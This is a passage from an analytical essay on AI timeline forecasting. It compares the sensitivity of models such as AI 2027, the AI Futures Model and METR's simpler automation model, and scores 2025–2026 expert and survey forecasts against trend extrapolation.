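| Each doubling takes 10% more time | February 2039 | February 2031 |

With the same measurements, the choice of curve moves Lifland's date by almost 11 years. The accelerating curve also reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, no matter how short the starting horizon is. If AI had started with a horizon of 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, it would reach a 10-year horizon less than four months later on the accelerating curve, but more than two years later with steady doubling. In 2025, titotal criticized the forecast for this insensitivity to the data.

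Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for expecting acceleration. METR's doubling time had fallen from about 7 months to 3.5 since 2024. They also thought that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment, which they considered unavoidable because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

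By November 2026 the accelerating curve implies a doubling time of 2.5 months, and the steady-growth curve implies 4.5 months. METR's later estimate of 3.6 months falls between the two, but it is an average over recent models on a changed set of tasks, so it doesn't show which curve is better.

Their second method starts from the date when AI reaches the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the months needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work. There was little data on most of the seven gaps. Lifland's median estimates for them add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and those from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch add up to about 75. They disagreed most about working without feedback such as automatic tests, where Lifland estimated 6 months and FutureSearch about 18. The method gave Lifland a median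 of 2028 and FutureSearch a median of 2032.

In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods after receiving feedback, which delayed both median forecasts by two years, to 2029 and 2030. Separately, a bug in the code had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. In one example, the code had research going 3.06 times as fast as it would without AI, when the correct figure was 1.87. The bug changed the median by about nine months, an error most people could not have spotted from the final date alone.

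### Models with feedback from AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, released a new model with 33 inputs in December 2025. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, more effective compute automates more coding, which speeds up research, which in turn raises effective compute. In later stages, AI also automates "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments.

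METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that a single input for how quickly doublings get easier could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR considers the time horizon too poorly defined to pin that input down. Its own model has eight inputs and doesn't use the time horizon. The speed of improvement in AI's efficiency, S, is

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

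L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labor and extra compute help, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and if it can do 99%, each gets 100 times as many.

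The share f follows an S-curve as effective compute, C × S, grows. METR assumes that raising f from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. It also assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, that efficiency was then growing fivefold a year, and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. The compute figure agrees with Epoch AI's estimates. METR describes its inputs in general as educated guesses based on other timeline models and on asking around.

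In a rough calculation without the feedback, the date when AI reaches 99% of the tasks depends heavily on the guess about automation. The calculation starts AI at 37.5% and assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year. AI then reaches 99% at the end of 2028 if going from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 times as much effective compute, and in May 2034 if it takes 67 times as much. The middle of METR's range gives September 2031. Cutting compute growth from 2.6-fold to twofold a year delays that date by only eight months.

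The full model's median for 99% automation is late 2032, partly because it assumes slower growth in compute and staff after 2029. METR also leaves out any advantage from superhuman research taste and never lets AI do 100% of the work. It found that the date depended most on the speed of automation and on β, and that it fell after 2036 only when automation was slow and β was high.

METR takes the two models' similar results as a sign that the conclusions are robust to simplification. They are robust to changes in structure, but some of the simpler model's inputs came from models like the one it was used to check. METR thinks a hindcast is probably impossible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

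### Three updates in 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often enough to show what moves them. The table gives median dates for the automated coder.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. After METR updated its trend and tested new models, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a steady rate, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 19 months and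 the lower requirement by another 6, so most of his revision came from measurements.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted much of the criticism of the time horizon. They wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people strongly disagreed about whether growth would accelerate. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer's work.

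The simplest uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Evidence for the starting value ranged from 1.04 to 1.2 in a METR study, probably an underestimate, to an average of 4 in a survey of Anthropic staff. Starting from 1.2 instead gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027.

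This method is much less sensitive to the threshold for success. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the full model's figure, adds less than four months to the forecast. Lifland's earlier range for the required horizon, by contrast, ran from one month to 1,200 years.

Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on horizon, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. These estimates were not independent, because the same person chose the inputs for all three and better coding models raise all three measures. The update acknowledges that existing views may have subconsciously influenced the inputs.

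The largest revision followed METR's assessment in November that Anthropic's progress had sped up about 1.9-fold. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets.

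They then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure. In these, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI, was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the date was later, because the remaining simulations had slower growth up to November than most of the others. The filtered result comes from the extremes of distributions that the forecasters had chosen by judgment, so it is weaker than a forecast from a model whose original predictions matched the new data.

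Simpler extrapolations of research taste, uplift and Anthropic's automation figures gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters on the team now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

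In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the explanation of the speedup. Companies have good reason to give researchers more compute for experiments when AI makes them more productive, and doubling that compute could by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also doubts Anthropic staff's reports of very large productivity gains, because if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models.

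OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40%, which Tadepalli converts to a labor speedup of about 1.3-fold and an overall speedup of 1.10 to 1.12. This probably underestimates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%.

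### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project also makes forecasts by comparing the actual pace of AI progress with the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had raised this estimate to about 75% by July, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

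The result depends on the averaging method. In the February grading, averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, while the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The overall grade also didn't show a large error in the measure that matters most for the feedback. In the February grading, AI's speedup of software research was only 17% of the prediction. The November update put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change is probably measurement error, since both figures depend heavily on people's estimates of uplift, though research may also have sped up enormously in those nine months.

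### Pooling four estimates of efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which Tadepalli published in October 2026, combines estimates with explicit weights. It asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Two conditions must hold. AI must take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough, and each doubling of research effort must at least double the work AI can do with a given amount of compute. The "efficiency return" measures the second condition:

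efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

Progress can keep accelerating only if the return is above one. The paper uses the number of staff at AI laboratories to estimate that research effort grows 2.4-fold a year (0.86 in natural logarithms).

The model pools four estimates of how fast efficiency improves. Half the weight goes to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for GPQA Diamond, which is based on the prices of open-weight models and equals 3.2-fold a year (1.17 in natural log units). Three estimates based on training get a sixth each. Tadepalli prefers the price-based estimate because the model concerns compute for running AI researchers, but includes the others because the price data cover few models and a short period.

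The pooled estimate is 0.92, so the return is 1.07. If the pool is a weighted geometric average, the three training estimates must average about 0.72. Given that average, other weights produce these results.

| Weight on inference prices | Efficiency growth | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| 50% (published) | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| 25% (equal weights) | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.84 |

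The central estimate falls below one if inference prices get less than about 36% of the weight, so equal weights, which often work best elsewhere, would reverse the conclusion. There is a good argument for giving inference prices more weight, because they are the measure closest to the quantity in the model. But that measure is also fragile, since Gundlach and colleagues found almost no price decline on GPQA when they included every open-weight model.

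The paper presents its conclusion as similarly uncertain. Both conditions held in 49% of its simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. They held in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

Knowing the exact growth rate of the time horizon would remove almost none of the uncertainty. Using the 196-day doubling time since 2019 instead of the 131-day doubling time since 2023 lowers the return for taking over tasks from 3.45 to about 2.3, which is still well above one.

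### Which inputs move the date

The table compares the other models. The figures for biological anchors, AI 2027 and uplift come from simple calculations using the published inputs, and the first figure for the AI Futures Model is METR's. The remaining figures come from the rough calculations above.

| Model | Change to a judged input | Effect | Change to a measured input | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
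| Biological anchors | Ten times as much compute needed | 4 years later | Hardware growth of 0.17 OOM a year instead of 0.12 | 5 years earlier |
| AI 2027, with a 10-year horizon needed | Accelerating growth instead of steady | 3 years earlier | Doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.5 | 5 years later |
| AI Futures Model | Doublings get easier more slowly | Up to 21 years later | Doubling time of 4 months instead of 5.5 | 19 months earlier |
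| METR's simpler model | Automation step takes 67 times as much effective compute instead of 4.5 | 5 years later | Compute growth of 2-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold | 8 months later |
| Uplift extrapolation | Target of 32 instead of 20 | 4 months later | Current uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | 12 months later |

The table can't rank the models because the changes are of different sizes, but it does show that measured inputs can move a date by years. In AI 2027, though, both doubling times came from METR's data, and someone had to decide which period to trust. The two largest effects of judgment come from converting a measured quantity into a real ability, such as estimating how much effective compute it takes to automate the next share of research. Repeated experiments on how much faster people work with AI might settle that, but more benchmark results of the usual kind won't.

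### Information or belief

The final dates mostly reflect the forecasters' beliefs. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and had access to the same data, yet their medians were 26 months apart. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030 and October 2070. Lifland had also moved the final date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Three months later, the evidence suggested the model had underestimated the speedup from AI.

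Forecasters have still learned new things from their models. In November 2025 Lifland moved his median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2033 to 2035 because of early results from the AI Futures Model. The 4% probability was a clear, dated failure that the team could investigate, whereas a bare forecast of "around 2029" would not have specified how fast research should be going in November 2026. Tadepalli used simulations to identify efficiency growth as the quantity most worth measuring.

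Readers can learn more from a model's conditional results than from its median, because they can check each part of a claim such as "If automation follows this curve and compute keeps growing at this rate, AI will do 99% of AI research by 2032." Averaging the medians of several such models adds little information, because the forecasters share METR's data, borrow one another's inputs and revise their dates after the same news.

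## Judgment and trend on the same AI questions

Most of the dates in AI timeline models are still in the future. But analysts can now check some year-ahead forecasts of benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue, and see whether a simple extrapolation from the same date would have done better. The extrapolations below were calculated from published starting values after the outcomes were known.

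### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents, whom AI Digest found mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, expected unusually fast progress. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The corresponding year in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047.

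| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Growth forecast | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.8-fold | 1.9-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 2.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 3.0-fold | 8.5-fold |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 4.6-fold | 8.2-fold |
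| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 2.1-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 3.4-fold | 6.5-fold |

For the four tests scored in percentages, growth means growth in the odds of a correct answer. A strong human solution scores 1 on RE-Bench, and scores can go higher. The revenue figures are annualized (one month's revenue times 12).

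The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. They look less accurate in odds than in percentages. Respondents expected the odds to grow two- to fivefold on all four tests, but actual growth ranged from 1.7-fold to 8.5-fold. They were roughly right about the general pace but much worse at predicting which tests would see the fastest progress.

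The FrontierMath median also looks better than it should, because errors in opposite directions cancelled. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

### Where respondents extrapolated

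A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Epoch AI found two likely causes for the error on Cybench, the benchmark where forecasts were furthest off. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating from existing scores. Many also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned from a trend. They noted that scores usually climb fast once a test reaches the steep part of its S-curve. Their forecasts of about 90% were too high. On RE-Bench, respondents with mid-range forecasts relied more on past rates of improvement, though they got different answers depending on the data they used. A few respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the theoretical maximums for the seven tasks.

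FrontierMath was less than two months old when the survey opened, so it had no trend to extend. A cruder rule can be applied to all four percentage tests by assuming that the odds of success grow at the same rate on each. The odds grew about fourfold on average. With that rate, the rule gives 91% on SWE-bench Verified, 68% on Cybench, and 56% on both OSWorld and FrontierMath. Even though the rate was chosen in hindsight, the rule's average error is 14 percentage points, compared with 10 for the respondents and 30 for a forecast of no change.

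The respondents therefore knew something a uniform rule leaves out, although about a third answered before o3 and so started from lower scores. Averaging their forecasts with the rule's gives an error of 12 points, worse than the respondents alone. Both missed in the same direction on three of the four tests, so averaging cancelled little of the error. Four tests are too few for a firm conclusion, and a separate trend line for each test might have done better than the uniform rule, especially on Cybench.

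Many respondents extrapolated revenue but still forecast far too little, commonly assuming growth of two- to threefold a year. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date, since it was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the December total for OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion. Applying the same 3.4-fold growth to that figure would have given a median of about $22 billion, so the outdated starting figure accounts for roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale.

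A forecaster who noticed the date could have allowed for 16 months of growth instead of 12. Over 16 months, $4.7 billion grows to $20 billion if it triples each year and $30 billion if it quadruples. The $30 billion figure is almost exactly right, but few people in late 2024 had a good reason to choose fourfold growth over threefold.

Some respondents also gave 80% ranges. These ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time across the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue. The benchmark figure is close to the intended 80%, but it comes from about 130 to 150 people forecasting each of the same five outcomes, so it is weaker evidence of good calibration than the same coverage over hundreds of separate questions would be.

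The survey also asked about events with little or no trend. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy risk, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. All three happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as the score from answering 50% each time.

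The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual figure rose from about 0.4% to 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. People who expect rapid progress in AI may also overestimate how soon others will notice it.

### LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026

The LEAP panel answered a question that could also be answered directly by extrapolating a trend. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

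About 8.4 months remained in the year. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as it had on average from 2019 to 2025, it would double 1.2 times and reach 3.4 hours (1.5 × 2^1.2), which is also the experts' median. If it doubled every four months, it would double 2.1 times and reach 6.4 hours.

The match doesn't prove that the experts extended the long-run trend, since some may have doubled the current figure and added a little. However, *METR time horizons now 10x year* had published the faster trend months earlier, and its tenfold yearly growth would have given about 7.6 hours.

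On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had moved most of the way to the experts' year-end forecast. Part of this speed comes from a delay in measurement, because METR measures models some time after companies finish them. Any model that METR had not yet tested in April could already have had a longer horizon than the record. Forecasters can avoid some of this problem by starting the trend line from the record model's release date instead of the survey date. If the 1.5-hour model was two months old at the time of the survey, the seven-month trend gives 4.2 hours for the end of the year.

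METR's November figure, a horizon of up to 27 hours, is for 50% success. In METR's 2025 study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. If that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon in November was between 4.5 and 7 hours. The seven-month trend gives 3 hours for that date and the four-month trend gives 5, so the four-month trend looks closer. The 80% range is only an estimate, and METR had changed its tasks since the 2025 study.

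The panel's longer-range forecast departs further from both trends. The median dates panelists gave for an 80% horizon of eight hours were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would end in September 2027 at the slower rate and February 2027 at the faster one.

Together, the experts' two medians imply a sharp slowdown. They expected the horizon to more than double in the last eight months of 2026, then to take at least three more years to go from 3.4 to 8 hours, a doubling time of about two and a half years or longer. Some experts may have had specific reasons to expect this, such as limits on compute. But the medians also fit Alexander's suspicion that people choose a time span that sounds reasonable without working out the growth rate it implies. The median on each question can come from a different panelist,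 so the calculation describes the group and may not describe any individual in it.

Experts missed by more on an earlier LEAP question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. The median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

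A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems and that the best models had each solved one. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about one more problem in a year. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, luck could have moved its score by many points, but a score of five would be unlikely if its true success rate were as low as 14%. The same reader noted that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI models had solved.

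### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra, whose biological anchors report had given a median of about 2052 for transformative AI, finished third in the 2025 AI Digest survey. She overestimated most of the benchmarks and, like nearly everyone else, badly underestimated revenue. On January 14, 2026, she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra later explained that the long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours, and that she raised the figure to 24 because recent growth might be faster.

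With that adjustment, Cotra in effect gave the faster trend a weight of 30%. Starting from Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 18 hours at the end of 2026, and a four-month doubling time gives about 47. Cotra's figure of 24 hours is 30% of the way from 18 to 47 on a logarithmic scale.

Less than two months later, Cotra judged the forecast much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the model had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. She guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

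That rate is almost the same as the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. But the longest horizon they reported for a public model was 27 hours. If that horizon keeps growing at the same rate, it will be about 35 hours at the end of December.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 50% horizon | Ratio to 35 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling from November 2025 | 18 hours | 0.5 |
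| Cotra, January | 24 hours | 0.7 |
| Four-month doubling from November 2025 | 47 hours | 1.3 |
| Cotra, March | Over 100 hours | At least 2.9 |

By this estimate, Cotra's January forecast was closer than the March forecast that replaced it. Her growth rate in March was correct, so the overshoot must come mainly from the starting point. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, and a record-setting measurement is more likely than an ordinary one to be too high by chance. Cotra said that she did not take the specific number literally, but her new forecast was about as high as it would have been if she had.

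The changed task set could account for some or all of the difference. METR's November tasks were much longer than the old ones, and the same model can have a different horizon on different tasks. Every gap in the table except March's is also smaller than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler gave for a systematic error in human completion times. Cotra's March guess referred to the kinds of software tasks in the older set, on which METR may never measure the latest models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, although the results were consistent with roughly on-trend progress.

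Averaging Cotra's January forecast with the four-month trend, with equal weights on a logarithmic scale, gives 34 hours. That is almost exactly right, but it is a single case, and anyone choosing the faster trend now has the benefit of hindsight. Averaging her forecast with the seven-month trend instead gives 21 hours, which is less accurate than her forecast alone.

Cotra's other forecasts stayed closer to a trend. In January, the best model scored 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She forecast 169, almost exactly what the trend implied. Lee reports a top score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, a rise of 12 points compared with the 15 Cotra expected.

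Cotra forecast $110 billion for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She described this as about a fivefold increase, which was her best guess for growth in the previous year, but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from. Fivefold growth would have given about $150 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion in July, so $150 billion will probably be more accurate than her forecast of $110 billion.

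Cotra had no trend to use when forecasting whether AI would fully automate AI research. In January she gave a 10% chance that this would happen by the end of 2026. In March she considered that figure about right and wrote that, for the first time, she knew of no reliable trend that would rule out automation in the near future.

### Todd's review of eighteen months

Todd's October 2026 review covers more forecasts, including his own. In early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to its earlier pace. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, but progress continued at the faster pace.

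Forecasting between the two trends was sensible at the time. Over 18 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 3.8 times as much as one that doubles every seven. A forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale is off by a factor of about two whichever trend holds, while a forecast that follows one trend is either right or off by a factor of almost four. But the same trend tends to hold across many questions, so a forecaster who takes the midpoint on all of them tends to miss in the same direction, as Todd mostly did. Todd also says he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

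After joining LEAP in August 2025, Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but his forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the AI Digest respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. The respondents had answered before he joined LEAP, so having more recent data did not guarantee a better forecast.

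A trend would have helped here, but how much it helped depends on the starting point, which is arbitrary. The record rose from 2% to 24% in December 2024 and stood at 40.7% a year later. If the odds grew by the same factor over the next year as they did from 24% to 40.7%, the record would reach 60% by the end of 2026. Measuring the growth from 2%, the record only weeks earlier, gives 96%.

Todd says his second mistake was measuring benchmark progress in percentage points instead of on a logarithmic scale, which made early gains look smaller than they were. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate. He forecast an 80% time horizon of 6 hours for the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9 hours, while most panelists forecast about 3. His forecast is close to the four-month extrapolation of 6.4 hours.

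Todd also finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He thinks a reader who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. He counts the AI 2027 scenario among the most accurate forecasts, though it too underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

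Todd's ranking is informal. He chose the questions, and most of them concern capabilities and revenue, where nearly all forecasts have been too low. Including public concern about AI, or the carbon capture question from the 2022 tournament, would have made cautious forecasters look better. He also included his own predictions, although he judges them harshly. On LEAP's time-horizon questions, the superforecasters expected slightly more progress than the experts, the opposite of his ranking.

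### The test that is missing

There seems to be no controlled test on AI questions that compares a trend, human forecasts and a combination of the two. In every comparison above, somebody chose at least one element, such as the growth rate, the starting date or the list of questions, after the outcome was at least partly known. In the examples worked out here, averaging helped once and hurt twice, and a different choice of trend would have changed the count.

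A proper test would begin with a written rule for the trend, stating which past data to use, how far back to go, whether to work in logarithms or odds, and what to do when a benchmark has only one or two past scores. Researchers would apply the same rule to every question and publish the resulting forecasts before any come due. They would also decide in advance how to combine the trend with expert judgment, with equal weights as the obvious default. For time horizons, they would also have to name the task set, so that a revision like METR's in November could not change the outcome.

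Researchers would divide the panelists at random. One group would forecast without seeing the trend, and researchers would then average their forecasts with it. Another group would see the trend and adjust it, giving a reason for each change. Comparing the two would show whether it is better to average separate forecasts with the trend or to let people adjust the trend themselves. The comparison would work best for trends that few panelists have seen, such as scores on an obscure benchmark or next quarter's data center capacity.

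The hardest requirement to meet is the number of questions. If the trend and the human forecasts are equally accurate and unbiased, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them cuts the mean squared error by a quarter. Researchers would then need about 110 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With a correlation of 0.8, they would need about 300. The AI Digest survey had 11 questions, and errors on AI questions are far from independent. Repeating the test over several years would help more than adding questions to a single year, because one surprise such as o3 can affect all the questions that resolve at the same time.

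Much of the data may already exist. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a successor to the AI Digest survey, covering benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The new survey closed on January 25, 2026, and its forecasts resolve at the end of December. LEAP has collected forecasts every month since mid-2025, many of them for quantities whose past values are published. Researchers could apply one trend rule to all these questions, using only data from before each survey closed, and score the three kinds of forecast together.

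Such a study would be a hindcast for the trend, so whoever wrote the rule would know roughly how 2026 had turned out. They could reduce the influence of hindsight by reporting results for several reasonable rules, including both the seven-month and four-month versions of METR's trend. For LEAP's questions about 2027 and 2030, they can still register the rule before anyone knows the answers.
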